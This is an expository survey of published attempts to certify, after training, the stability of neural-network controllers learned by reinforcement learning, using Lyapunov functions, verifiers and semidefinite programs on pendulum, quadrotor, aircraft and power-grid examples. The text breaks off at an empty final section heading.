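# Published attempts to certify the stability of reinforcement-learned controllers after training

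## What it means to certify a controller that is already trained

Certifying stability means proving, rather than observing, that a controlled machine will settle where it should. A controller reads the state of a system (the angle and speed of a pendulum, say) and chooses an action, such as a motor torque. Engineers have long proved stability with a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. They study one scalar function, which must keep decreasing as the system moves, instead of studying every possible motion.

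Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a controller by trial and error against a reward, has made the problem harder. The resulting controllers are usually neural networks. They often work very well in simulation, but a simulation covers only the starting states that somebody tried, so it does not prove that they are stable. Since about 2018, several groups of researchers have tried to prove stability after training, without changing the network.

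### Policies, pendulums and quadrotors

In reinforcement learning, a controller is usually called a *policy*, a function π that maps the state x to an action u = π(x). The machine's state changes according to x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), where k counts time steps. Substituting a fixed policy into this rule gives x(k+1) = g(x(k)), with g(x) = f(x, π(x)). This combined system is called the *closed loop*. Policies act partly at random during training, but Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) point out in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* that only the most likely action counts at test time, so g is deterministic.

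The inverted pendulum is one of two machines often used as tests. Its state consists of two numbers, the angle from upright and the angular velocity, and its motor has limited torque. In the version from Gymnasium, a public collection of reinforcement learning tasks, the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so a good policy has to swing it back and forth first.

The planar quadrotor is a drone confined to a vertical plane. Its state consists of six numbers (two positions, the pitch angle and the three corresponding velocities), and its policy sets two rotor thrusts. The drone can move sideways only by tilting, which couples the six numbers.

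The classical way to get a policy for either machine is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. The engineer replaces the dynamics near the target with a linear approximation, penalises squared deviation and squared effort, and solves for the matrix K that makes u = Kx optimal. Its stability guarantee holds only in a small neighbourhood where the linear approximation is accurate, as Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) note in *Neural Lyapunov Control*.

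Proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, needs no linear approximation. It runs the current network in simulation, estimates which actions led to more reward than expected, and shifts the network towards them, limiting the size of each update. The procedure does not check that the state converges.

### Stability, and a system small enough to do by hand

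An *equilibrium* is a state where the closed loop stays if it starts there. By convention, it is at the origin, x = 0. The equilibrium is *asymptotically stable* if motions that start close enough converge to it and, for any distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every motion starting within δ of it stays within ε. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium. This region is the whole state space for a linear system with an asymptotically stable equilibrium, but for a nonlinear system it may be small and oddly shaped, and it usually can't be written down exactly.

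A linear example shows most of what can go wrong. Take x(k+1) = Ax(k) with

A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]],

and think of the policy as already absorbed into A. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, which is below 1 in magnitude, so every motion dies out. It does not die out politely, though. The upper right entry of A^k is 4k × 0.5^k, which stands at 2 for the first two steps before it starts to shrink, and in the meantime it can throw the state outwards. Starting from (0, 1):

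| Step | State | Squared length | V(x) = x'Px |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 13.19 |
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 12.19 |
| 2 | (2, 0.25) | 4.06 | 7.94 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.125) | 2.27 | 3.87 |
| 4 | (1, 0.0625) | 1.004 | 1.61 |
| 5 | (0.625, 0.031) | 0.39 | 0.60 |

The distance from the origin grows in the first step, which by itself would suggest that the system is unstable. The last column is not misleading in this way, and it is an example of the kind of function used in Lyapunov's method.

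### Lyapunov's conditions

In discrete time, a continuous function V is a *Lyapunov function* for the closed loop if

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x;
- V(g(x)) − V(x) < 0 for every x other than 0.

If such a function exists, the origin is asymptotically stable. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2021) requires V to fall at each step by at least the squared length of x, a slightly stronger condition that makes the reason easy to see. Because V never goes below zero, its total fall along a motion cannot exceed its starting value. The squared lengths therefore have a finite sum, however long the motion lasts, so they must tend to zero.

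For the linear example, one can require exactly that fall. With V(x) = x'Px, the requirement becomes A'PA − P = −I, whose solution is P ≈ [[1.33, 1.78], [1.78, 13.19]]. Both eigenvalues of P are positive, so V is positive away from the origin and is a valid Lyapunov function. In the table, V drops by 1 on the first step and by 4.25 on the second, which is the squared length of the state at the start of each step, as required. P weights the second coordinate most heavily because a unit of x₂ later produces the large excursion in x₁.

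The squared length is a reasonable *candidate* (a function proposed before its conditions have been proved), but it does not meet them. Over any five steps, however, it falls to at most 40 per cent of its starting value, and some later certificates require only a multi-step decrease of this kind.

In continuous time the state moves along dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), and the decrease condition requires V to have a negative slope along this motion, ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0, away from the origin. V must therefore have a gradient, so Chang and colleagues build it from smooth tanh units rather than ReLU units, max(0, z), which have a kink.

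Solving an equation gives the Lyapunov function of a linear system. No such equation exists for a pendulum controlled by a neural network, so people search for a Lyapunov function instead.

### Why the certified region is smaller than the checked one

Computer programs check a nonlinear decrease condition over a bounded domain, typically a box B, rather than over all of space. Even if V falls at every nonzero state in B, some states in B may not converge to zero, because the system can leave B. In the example, let B be the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. V falls at every nonzero state in B, yet the system moves from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), which is outside the square. In a nonlinear problem, the program would not have checked the decrease condition there.

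To guarantee convergence, a certificate can use a *sublevel set* of the Lyapunov function V, meaning the states where V is below some threshold ρ. If the set lies inside the domain where the decrease condition was checked, a motion that starts in the set stays there, because V decreases at every step, and converges to the origin. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, state the continuous-time version, that every compact sublevel set on which V strictly decreases, except at the origin, is an inner estimate of the region of attraction.

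Discrete time needs a little more care, since the state jumps. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give a condition that a program can check over the whole box. For every x in B, one of the following must hold:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, in which case x is outside the set and does not matter; or
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some fixed κ between 0 and 1, and g(x) is still in B.

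The part of B where V < ρ is then a *certified region*. In the 2-by-2 example, the largest ellipse V < ρ that fits inside the square has ρ ≈ 1.09 and covers about 23 per cent of it. The condition of Li and colleagues also allows the sides of the square to cut off the ellipse, provided that the next state stays in the square. This raises ρ to about 2.84 and the coverage to about 43 per cent. The true region of attraction contains the whole square. A small certified region is weak evidence that the policy is poor, because the region also depends on V and on the domain.

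Once V is known, finding the best ρ is a separate, simpler problem. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) uses bisection, testing a threshold, then raising it if the check succeeds and lowering it if the check fails.

### Propose, fit, check, refit

Most of the methods find V for a fixed policy by running some version of a loop that the verification literature calls counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

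1. Choose a family of candidates with adjustable parameters, such as quadratic forms or neural networks.
2. Sample some states, run the closed loop one step from each, and fit the parameters so that Lyapunov's conditions hold at those states.
3. Search the whole domain for a *counterexample*, a state where the fitted candidate violates a condition.
4. If one turns up, add it to the samples and fit again.
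5. Stop when the search proves that no counterexample exists, when the family runs out of candidates, or when the time does.

*Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020) describes a fitting step that considers only a finite number of points and a checking step that works over the continuous domain. This means only the checking step (step 3) is rigorous.

The loop can be run by hand on the linear example with the family V(x) = x₁² + p x₂², which has a single parameter p. Start at p = 1, the squared length. The state (0, 1) is a counterexample, and for V to fall there p must exceed 5.33. So try p = 6. Now (0, 1) is fine, but at (1, 1) V rises from 7 to 7.75, and repairing that needs p above 7. Try p = 8. The change in V over one step is then −0.75(x₁ − 4x₂/3)² − 2x₂²/3, which is negative everywhere except at the origin. The loop stops with a proof. (This V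 differs from x'Px. Lyapunov functions are not unique, and any valid one will do.)

*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) automates the same idea for fixed ReLU policies and general quadratic forms x'Px. The first candidate is P = ½I, which makes x'Px half the squared length of x. Each counterexample adds one linear inequality on the entries of P, and the next candidate is a kind of centre of the matrices that remain, so every failure removes a good part of the search space. If the valid matrices include a ball of radius r, the loop ends within order n³/r² rounds, where n is the number of state variables.

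Neural candidates have no comparable guarantee. They are fitted by gradient descent on a penalty. Chang and colleagues call theirs the *Lyapunov risk*, the average amount by which the candidate violates the conditions over the samples. Their loop also adjusts the controller, so a counterexample can change the policy as well as V. This joint training is easier in one important respect than certifying a fixed policy, where only V can change.

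### Checking some states and checking all of them

A *sampled check* evaluates the conditions at finitely many states, so it can pass a candidate that violates them elsewhere. In the example, the two counterexamples above require only p > 7, whereas the true threshold is 64/9, about 7.11. The candidate with p = 7.05 passes at both but fails at (4, 3), where it rises from 79.45 to 79.86. It fails in under 6 per cent of directions, so ten random directions would miss all the failing ones a little over half the time. More samples help, but they still leave large gaps in a six-dimensional state space.

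One way to cover the gaps between samples is to use a *Lipschitz constant*, an upper bound L on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If V falls by at least m at a sampled state, and the one-step change in V has Lipschitz constant L, then V also falls everywhere within distance m/L of that state. For p = 8 on the square, L is just under 7. V falls by 0.75 at (1, 0), so this sample proves that V falls within a disc of radius about 0.1. Overlapping discs that cover a region prove that V falls throughout it. However, the fall in V shrinks with the square of the distance to the origin, so the discs shrink too, and no finite number of them can reach the equilibrium.

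*Formal verification* is a computation that proves the conditions hold for every state in a region. A Lipschitz bound with a fine enough grid qualifies. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos contrast such bounds with statistical arguments, which need less computation but give only a probability, and with solvers that search directly for counterexamples. *Hyperlyve* (2026), which introduces a method for certifying piecewise-affine neural Lyapunov functions in parallel, lists the main families of solver in earlier work.

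A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether any values make a logical formula true. Here the formula describes a violation, in which x is in the domain and either V(x) ≤ 0 or V fails to decrease. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) checks the two conditions in separate solver queries. Chang and colleagues use the solver dReal, which handles functions like sine and tanh, but only to within a small tolerance. A result of "no solution" from dReal is reliable, but a solution it finds may satisfy only a slightly perturbed formula, so some counterexamples are spurious. These slow the process but don't invalidate the proof.

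**Mixed-integer programs.** Each ReLU is either on or off, so one binary variable and a few linear inequalities describe it exactly. Chen and colleagues encode the policy this way and maximise V(g(x)) − V(x) over the domain outside a small box around the origin. A negative maximum proves that V decreases at each step throughout that region. If the maximum is zero or more, the state that attains it is a counterexample. The drawback is that the number of on-off combinations can grow exponentially with the number of units.

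**Sums of squares.** Completing the square, as in the last round of the hand-worked loop, is a proof technique that a semidefinite program can automate for polynomials. Korda extends it to ReLU policies by noting that y = max(0, z) is equivalent to the three polynomial relations y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y(y − z) = 0. Units such as tanh have no exact description of this type.

**Bound propagation** tools carry guaranteed bounds through the calculation, one operation at a time, and check whether the final bound has the right sign, without finding the exact maximum. The crudest version uses intervals. For the candidate with p = 8, the one-step fall is 0.75x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂². When x₁ is between 0.9 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.1, the first term is at least 0.6, the second subtracts at most 0.2, and the third is never negative, so the fall is at least 0.4 throughout that small box. The fall is never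 negative on the full square either, but the same arithmetic gives a lower bound of −2 there, which is too loose to prove it. Branch-and-bound tightens the bounds by cutting the square into smaller boxes and repeating the calculation on each. Li and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN, which propagates linear bounds (much tighter than intervals) and processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

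The last approach currently leads in the annual general-purpose competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch-and-bound, and that α,β-CROWN came first.

All these methods have trouble at the origin. The decrease there is exactly zero, so a box that contains the origin can never pass a strict test, and nearby the values are so small that rounding errors exceed them. The common fix is to leave out a small neighbourhood of the origin, which means the theorem proves only that every motion reaches that neighbourhood. Long and colleagues observe that policies from reinforcement learning often settle near the origin rather than at it, and for those policies nothing stronger is true. Chen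 and colleagues cover the omitted neighbourhood for policies that do have an equilibrium at the origin. Their closed loop is exactly linear in a small enough region around it, so the eigenvalues of one matrix determine what happens inside.

### How an attempt can end

A proof covers every state in the certified region, but only for the equations that the researchers wrote down, so it doesn't account for friction they left out. It also depends on the software being correct. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN on the contest's main track, and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The contest awards 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gives none for a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

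**A counterexample to the candidate** shows that V is not a Lyapunov function, but it does not show that the policy is unstable. In the linear example, the state (0, 1) rules out the squared length as a Lyapunov function, even though the system is stable from every starting state. This result is the easiest to misread, because a verifier will report it as "falsified" or "violated". The same caution applies when a whole family of candidates fails. If Chen and colleagues' loop runs out of matrices, it has proved that no quadratic Lyapunov function exists on the chosen domain, but a non-quadratic one may still work. In the linear example, a single counterexample rules out every multiple of the squared length.

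A timeout, or an answer of "unknown", means that the bounds were too loose or the boxes too many for the time available. More computation may or may not resolve it. Korda proves that no algorithm can decide, for every linear system under a ReLU network, whether the closed loop is globally asymptotically stable. Any given method will therefore fail on some instances, and nobody can compute in advance how large a search would be enough. The theorem concerns stability from all starting states and arbitrary networks, so it does not rule out a proof for a particular pendulum within a particular box of states.

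**A trajectory on which the policy itself fails** is the only one of these results that is evidence against the controller. A pendulum that is still moving after a thousand simulated steps may still settle upright, but one that comes to rest hanging down, or repeats a cycle exactly, never will. Long and colleagues report a PPO policy that fails to stabilise a pole on a moving cart from some starting states. No valid certificate can cover those states, whatever the choice of V or the amount of computing.

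## Neural Lyapunov functions fitted to a trained policy and tested at sampled states

The sublevel sets of a quadratic Lyapunov function V are ellipses, but the region of attraction of a nonlinear closed loop seldom is. Any part of the region outside the largest ellipse that fits inside it stays uncertified, however good the policy is. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) tried to remove this mismatch by making V a neural network and training it, with the policy fixed, until one of its sublevel sets took on the shape of the region.

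Richards and colleagues' method works with any policy that gives a Lipschitz continuous closed loop, so it could be applied to a reinforcement-learned one, but their experiment used an LQR policy, u = Kx, with the torque clipped at a limit. The experiment therefore tests how well a network can trace a region of attraction, but not whether reinforcement learning produces policies that are easy to certify.

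### A network that is positive by construction

The candidate is V(x) = φ(x)'φ(x), the squared length of the output of a network φ. A squared length is never negative, so V meets the first Lyapunov condition as long as φ outputs zero at the origin and nowhere else. Richards and colleagues design each layer to output zero only when its input is zero. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and applies an activation function, with no constant term, so a zero input gives a zero output. The activation must be zero only at zero, which is true of tanh but not of the ordinary ReLU, which sends every negative number to zero. The top block of W has the form G'G + εI, where G is free to vary and ε is a small positive constant. For any nonzero input y, y'(G'G + εI)y is at least ε times the squared length of y, so the layer's output cannot be zero. This construction requires each layer to be at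 least as wide as the one before it.

V is therefore positive away from the origin for any weights, and only the decrease condition remains to be learned and checked. Richards and colleagues train V as a classifier for the region of attraction. Given a certified sublevel set of the current V, V < c, they sample states from a somewhat larger sublevel set and simulate the closed loop from each for a fixed number of steps. They label a state "safe" if its trajectory ends inside the certified set, because all trajectories from that set converge. Gradient descent then pushes V below 1 at the safe states and above 1 at the others, with a heavy penalty on any safe state where V fails to decrease in one step. They then certify a sublevel set of the new V and repeat the process.

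Simulation only guides the shape of the Lyapunov function V. A wrong label may reduce coverage, but it can't cause an unsafe state to be certified, because each new set must pass a separate check. That check uses a grid of states and a Lipschitz constant L for the one-step change in V. It amounts to formal verification if L is valid, but it cannot succeed right next to the origin. Richards and colleagues report that violations tend to appear there during training and give those states extra weight, but they do not explain how the final check treats them.

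In the pendulum experiment, the torque limit was low enough that the pendulum could not recover past a certain angle. The neural V had three layers of 64 tanh units. After 18 rounds of ten gradient steps, its certified set covered most of the region of attraction, which Richards and colleagues had estimated by simulating a grid of starting states. Their plot shows the covered share approaching 1, but they give no final figure. The quadratic V from the LQR solution and a sixth-degree polynomial from a sum-of-squares program both certified smaller regions. However, sum-of-squares tools could not represent the clipped torque, so the program optimised the polynomial for a pendulum with no torque limit. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about polynomials fitted to the real closed loop.

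The procedure is computationally feasible for the pendulum because the system has only two state variables. A grid with 100 points per axis has 10,000 points for the pendulum but 10¹² for the planar quadrotor, which has six state variables. The procedure is also not guaranteed to find the whole region of attraction, since gradient descent can get stuck and the certified set can shrink from one round to the next. *Neural Lyapunov Redesign* (2020) uses the same network construction but also updates the policy to enlarge the region, so it trains the policy and the Lyapunov function jointly.

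### Certificates that tolerate small violations

Many reinforcement learning environments are simulators that provide no equations, so nobody can compute the Lipschitz constant L that a grid check needs for its guarantee. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Boffi, Tu and colleagues, 2020) shows that sampling can still give a probabilistic guarantee. If a fitted Lyapunov function V falls, with some margin to spare, along n trajectories from random starting states, the probability that V violates the condition somewhere along a new trajectory shrinks roughly as k/n, where k is the effective number of parameters in V. Boffi and colleagues convert this into an upper bound on the volume of the violating states, and the bound tends to zero as n grows. They also remark that Richards and colleagues give no guarantee that a fitted V generalises to new trajectories. That is true of the fitting,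 but the grid check provides the missing guarantee wherever it passes.

A small violating volume does not by itself prove anything about where the closed loop ends up. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, supply conditions under which it does. Their theorem concerns a ring-shaped region where V lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂, with the equilibrium outside it, in the hole. A state in the ring counts as bad if V is not falling there at a rate of at least aV, for some fixed a > 0. V may even rise at some of the bad states. The assumptions are that

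- each connected patch of bad states has a volume below a threshold, which depends on the system;
- V nowhere rises as fast as ac₁;
- the closed loop does not stand still anywhere in the ring.

A motion that starts slightly inside the outer edge then never crosses it, and after a finite time it stays in or near the hole, where V is at most slightly above c₁. This is weaker than asymptotic stability because the theorem does not cover what happens inside the hole.

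The proof assumes that V and the dynamics change at a limited rate from state to state, so any trajectory along which V rises must be surrounded by a tube of bad states with radius γ. The tube's volume grows with the distance travelled. A small patch of bad states has room only for a short tube, so the trajectory leaves before V can rise by more than it falls on the way in and out. The argument fails if the patch contains a second equilibrium, which even a tiny patch could, because a trajectory that starts there stays there and sweeps out no volume.

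The tolerated patches are very small. Liu and colleagues construct a planar system whose trajectories spiral into the origin except in a disc of radius 0.01, where they drift outwards near the centre. With V equal to the squared distance from the origin and a ring from radius 0.7 to radius 1, the disc's area is 0.000314, below the threshold of 0.000386, which is about 1/4,000 of the ring's area. The theorem therefore applies, and it guarantees that trajectories from nearly the whole ring come within 0.7044 of the origin. Liu and colleagues call the threshold "rather conservative" because their bound on γ is coarse.

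They also point out that random sampling can supply the bound on the volume of bad states. In this example, if about 19,000 random states in the ring showed no violation, one could be 99 per cent confident that the bad states take up less than the tolerated area. The approach is therefore practical for a planar system if one can also compute the threshold, which requires Lipschitz constants for the dynamics.

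### Four candidates for the inverted pendulum

Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, brought this theorem to reinforcement learning. Their algorithm trains a policy with PPO and, alongside it, a network V that they call a Lyapunov critic. The critic minimises the Lyapunov risk that Chang and colleagues had introduced for systems with known equations. Here the equations are unknown, so Chang and Gao replace the slope of V with a finite difference between consecutive states s and s′, a time Δt apart:

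R = average of [max(0, −V(s)) + max(0, (V(s′) − V(s))/Δt)] + V(0)²

The three terms of the risk penalise negative values of V, increases in V, and nonzero values of V at the equilibrium. A true Lyapunov function has zero risk, but so does the function that is zero everywhere, even with unlimited data. Anyone relying on a low risk therefore also has to examine V itself.

Chang and Gao also use the critic to train the policy. They add a penalty to PPO's advantage estimate for actions after which V rises, so the policy and V are learned together. To test the result, they divide the state space into cells, whose size should follow from a Lipschitz constant for the slope of V, and evaluate the finite difference at the centre of each cell. They then look for sublevel sets in which violations are sparse enough to meet the Almost Lyapunov conditions.

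Four candidate Lyapunov functions were compared on the inverted pendulum. One came from the Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC), an earlier algorithm that builds its candidate from a value function, which estimates future cost.

| Candidate V | Policy | Violations at sampled states | Validated region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-learned critic | Trained together with this critic | A few, near the centre | Yes, a sublevel set |
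| LAC candidate | Trained by LAC | Few overall, more near the upright position | Possible if it leaves out the innermost set, but invariant sets are hard to find |
| Network fitted to the policy | Trained by standard PPO | Many | None |
| LQR quadratic | Same as for the self-learned critic | Too many for the conditions | None |

Only the PPO row covers an attempt to certify a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning that did not aim for a certificate, and that attempt failed. Chang and Gao attribute the failure to the policy, arguing that stability is hard to enforce without a Lyapunov critic.

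Their other results undercut that explanation. The LQR quadratic failed on the same policy that was validated with the self-learned critic, so anyone who had tried only the quadratic would have drawn the wrong conclusion about that policy. LAC's policy stabilised the pendulum in every sampled trajectory, even though its candidate Lyapunov function had violations near the upright position and awkwardly large level sets. Chang and Gao infer that a better candidate may exist for LAC's policy, but they do not consider that this could also be true for PPO's.

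Chang and Gao also offer separate evidence about the PPO policy's behaviour. In their sample trajectories, the self-learned and LAC policies raise the pendulum without letting it fall, whereas PPO's swings it down first, though it too ends upright. But the motor is often too weak to raise the pendulum without a downward swing. The documentation for Gymnasium's *Pendulum* gives a torque limit of 2 N m and a gravity of 10 m/s², and it lists no change in behaviour since the version that Chang and Gao used. On a uniform rod of 1 kg and 1 m, gravity exerts a torque of 5 sin θ N m at an angle θ from upright, so near the top the motor can overcome it only within about 24°. If the rod starts by moving towards the top at the environment's largest starting speed, 1 rad/s, an energy balance puts the limit at about 39°. From anywhere lower, every policy has to let the rod swing back before it can reach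 the top. The difference between the trajectories may therefore reflect where they started as well as which policy produced them.

The swing does affect the search, however. V must keep decreasing even while the pendulum moves away from its target, so its contours must follow the path of the swing instead of closing neatly around the upright position. Fitting such a function may take a larger network and more training than a direct route would. If the upright position is asymptotically stable under the PPO policy, classical converse theorems guarantee that a Lyapunov function exists. The failed fit could therefore mean either that the search missed that function or that the position is not asymptotically stable. Long and colleagues note that certificates with a strict decrease at every step are difficult to construct for learned policies in general, so one failed fit is weak evidence against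 this policy's stability.

Two simple experiments that Chang and Gao do not report could separate these explanations. The first is to freeze the policy that passed, discard its critic and fit a new V from scratch with the same budget as PPO's candidate. If that fit also fails, the fitting is at fault. The second is to linearise the PPO closed loop at the point where it settles and examine the eigenvalues.

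The comparison is also small. The four plots involve three policies, one for each training algorithm, and the sample trajectories include a fourth, trained with soft actor-critic (SAC). Chang and Gao mention random seeds only for learning curves on two simulated walking robots, where they used five. They don't say how many they used for the pendulum, so the PPO result could be due to chance in a single training run. They also don't report the cell size, Lipschitz constant or number of samples for any of the plots.

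The successful row also has a gap, because Chang and Gao's restatement of the theorem leaves out the assumption that the closed loop never stands still in the ring. This assumption matters for a pendulum, since a 2 N m motor can hold the rod motionless at any angle up to about 24° from upright. A policy that held it there would produce the kind of small patch of violations that the theorem otherwise allows. The plots support a narrower claim, that a policy and a critic trained together match each other better than a policy and a candidate fitted afterwards.

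### A quadrotor with twelve state variables

Chang and Gao also trained a policy to fly a full quadrotor along a horizontal path by setting the speeds of its four rotors. The state consists of three positions, three rotation angles and the six corresponding velocities. Their algorithm produced a working controller, but LAC did not. They report that the Almost Lyapunov conditions hold inside a marked level set of the critic, and they show a trajectory consistent with this.

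The quadrotor is one of the largest systems with a reported validated region of this kind, and the validation rests on sampled values alone. No solver or Lipschitz computation covers the states in between, and a grid probably could not have covered them either. The theorem's threshold includes the volume of a ball of radius γ with one dimension fewer than the state, and for small γ this volume shrinks rapidly as the dimension grows. With the constants from Liu and colleagues' planar example, going to twelve dimensions reduces the tolerated volume from about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to about 5 × 10⁻³¹. A grid over the box from −1 to 1 in each dimension would need about 10³⁴ cells for a single violating cell to stay below that volume. The quadrotor's constants would differ, but they would have to be far more favourable to make such a grid feasible. The result is best read as showing a policy that flies well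 and a critic that passed its checks at the sampled states.

A third experiment gives some support to the idea that the critic's shape matters in practice. On a simulated car with four state variables, every algorithm learned to follow the training path. Chang and Gao report that their policy also tracked well on a path that the policies had not seen, and they attribute this to the region validated using its critic. LAC's critic showed no such region. One new path is weak evidence, and the policy may have tracked well because training with the critic made it more cautious, whether or not the region is real.

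### Learning V from old data

A critic describes one policy. As soon as training changes the policy, the data that Chang and Gao's critic learned from is out of date, and the algorithm has to collect more. Gill and Constantinescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by letting the function depend on the action as well as the state. Their network L(s, a) must satisfy a decrease condition on

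(L(s′, π(s′)) − L(s, a)) / Δt

where a is the action that some earlier policy took in state s, and π(s′) is the action that the current policy would take in the next state. Old transitions therefore remain usable. Averaging L(s, a) over the current policy's actions gives a function of the state alone, which is the candidate V.

Gill and Constantinescu also require the function V to fall by at least a fixed rate μ. This rules out the function that is zero everywhere, but it is too strict near the equilibrium. If V fell at rate μ everywhere except at the equilibrium, the system would arrive there within V/μ seconds, whereas a smooth closed loop typically approaches its equilibrium ever more slowly and never reaches it. They recognise that the loss with μ cannot reach zero, and propose training with μ but judging stability without it.

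Gill and Constantinescu add the decrease condition to the training loss as a penalty, in one version for SAC and another for PPO. The policy therefore changes along with the Lyapunov function, and the method does not certify a fixed policy. The construction would suit a frozen policy rather well, since the function could be fitted using every transition recorded while that policy was learning, but they do not try this.

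Their pendulum experiment is more informative about Chang and Gao's earlier method. Over ten seeds, the SAC version reached the highest reward in the fewest steps. They then plotted where each learned function rose along simulated trajectories. Their own function had few violations, while the functions from LAC and from Chang and Gao's algorithm had many. In 2021 Chang and Gao had found only a few violations for their critic, on a task with the same dynamics. The 2021 test covered the state space uniformly instead of following trajectories, and the trained networks were different too. Still, the algorithm does not seem to reliably produce a critic with as few violations as the 2021 one. In the later experiment, the policy from Chang and Gao's algorithm held the pendulum near upright, with some jitter, and closer than SAC and LAC did.

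Gill and Constantinescu did not validate the Almost Lyapunov conditions for any of the three functions. They write that their own function would have the largest region of attraction if the conditions were validated. On a simulated quadrotor with a 13-dimensional state, their version of PPO learned faster than Chang and Gao's algorithm and reached a similar reward. Standard PPO also followed the path, but with larger errors than their version. They do not report checking the Lyapunov conditions for the quadrotor, and they list stability guarantees as future work.

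## Certificates from bounds on how the neural network responds

One method avoids the gaps between sampled states by replacing the network with inequalities that its inputs and outputs always satisfy, then searching for a function V that decreases under every response the inequalities allow. The network's actual response is one of these, so V decreases under it too.

If the inequalities and V are both quadratic, the search becomes a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices whose eigenvalues must have a given sign. Such a program is convex, so the solver cannot get stuck in a poor local solution as gradient descent can. Within numerical tolerance, the solver either finds a valid V or shows that this program has no solution.

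### One tanh unit

An example is the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), whose state moves away from zero without control, combined with the policy u = −0.6 tanh(x). The closed loop has equilibria at zero and at about ±2.98, and it converges to zero from any state between the outer two.

A *sector bound* confines a function between two straight lines through the origin. With w = tanh(x), the bound is

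(w − αx)(x − w) ≥ 0,

which means that w lies between αx and x. For all x, the best possible α is 0, because tanh flattens out while x keeps growing. On an interval from −r to r, α rises to tanh(r)/r. The smaller the interval, the closer tanh is to a straight line and the tighter the bound. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use both versions and note that the global one is often too coarse to prove stability.

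Now try V(x) = x². Over one step it changes by 0.44x² − 1.44xw + 0.36w². To prove that this is negative, it is enough to find a number λ ≥ 0 for which

0.44x² − 1.44xw + 0.36w² + λ(w − αx)(x − w) < 0

for every pair (x, w) except (0, 0). The added term is never negative for the real tanh, so the change in V must be negative by itself. The left side is a quadratic form in x and w, so the condition holds exactly when both eigenvalues of this matrix are negative:

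[[0.44 − αλ, (1 + α)λ/2 − 0.72], [(1 + α)λ/2 − 0.72, 0.36 − λ]].

With the global bound, α = 0, the top left entry is 0.44 for every λ, so the proof fails. This happens because the bound allows w = 0, a policy that does nothing, and this plant is unstable without control. On the interval |x| ≤ 1.9, α is just over 0.5, and λ = 1.2 works. Some λ works whenever α exceeds 1/3, which is true for every r below 2.98. In this example, the certificate recovers the whole region of attraction.

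*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) gives the general form of the decrease condition for a linear plant, with V(x) = x'Px and the network's output in place of w. P then becomes an unknown alongside the multipliers λ, but the problem stays convex because both appear linearly.

### Bounding the slopes of the whole policy

In *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, Jin and Lavaei (2018) ignore the policy's weights and assume only that each partial derivative ∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ, the sensitivity of action i to observation j, stays between two limits. If their semidefinite program has a solution for a given set of limits, the stability guarantee covers every policy within them, including one that is still learning. A journal version appeared in *IEEE Access* in 2020.

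Jin and Lavaei certify that the learned policy does not destabilise a plant that is stable without it, so an unstable plant first needs a conventional controller. The guarantee is a finite L₂ gain, which means that the total energy of the state's deviations is at most a fixed multiple of the total energy of the disturbances. It does not include a region of attraction.

The method was tested on four aircraft flying in formation and on a standard model of the New England power grid. The results are the largest Lipschitz constants for which the program could certify the policy.

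| Information used about the policy | Aircraft | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant only | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which observations each action depends on | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also the signs of the partial derivatives | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The last row has weaker evidence than the others. Jin and Lavaei based limits on their observation that many derivatives kept nearly the same sign during training, but they did not prove that the signs hold at every state.

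Jin and Lavaei trained the policies with trust region policy optimization, a forerunner of PPO, but they added penalties for abrupt changes in the action and scaled the weights down whenever the network's Lipschitz constant exceeded the certified value. The policies still improved on the existing controllers, cutting the control cost from 58.3 to 41.0 for the aircraft and from 50.8 to 23.9 for the grid. Without these limits, the grid policy did slightly better at first, but its performance began to fall after about 500 iterations, and it eventually disrupted the grid. Its Lipschitz constant had grown without bound, which suggests that policies from unmodified training may well fall outside the certified set.

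In the nonlinear examples, the bounds on the sine terms hold only while each aircraft's roll angle stays within 90° and the grid's phase differences stay within 60°. Jin and Lavaei do not compute a set of starting states from which the system is guaranteed to stay within these limits, so there is no certified region to compare with a simulated one.

### Bounding every unit

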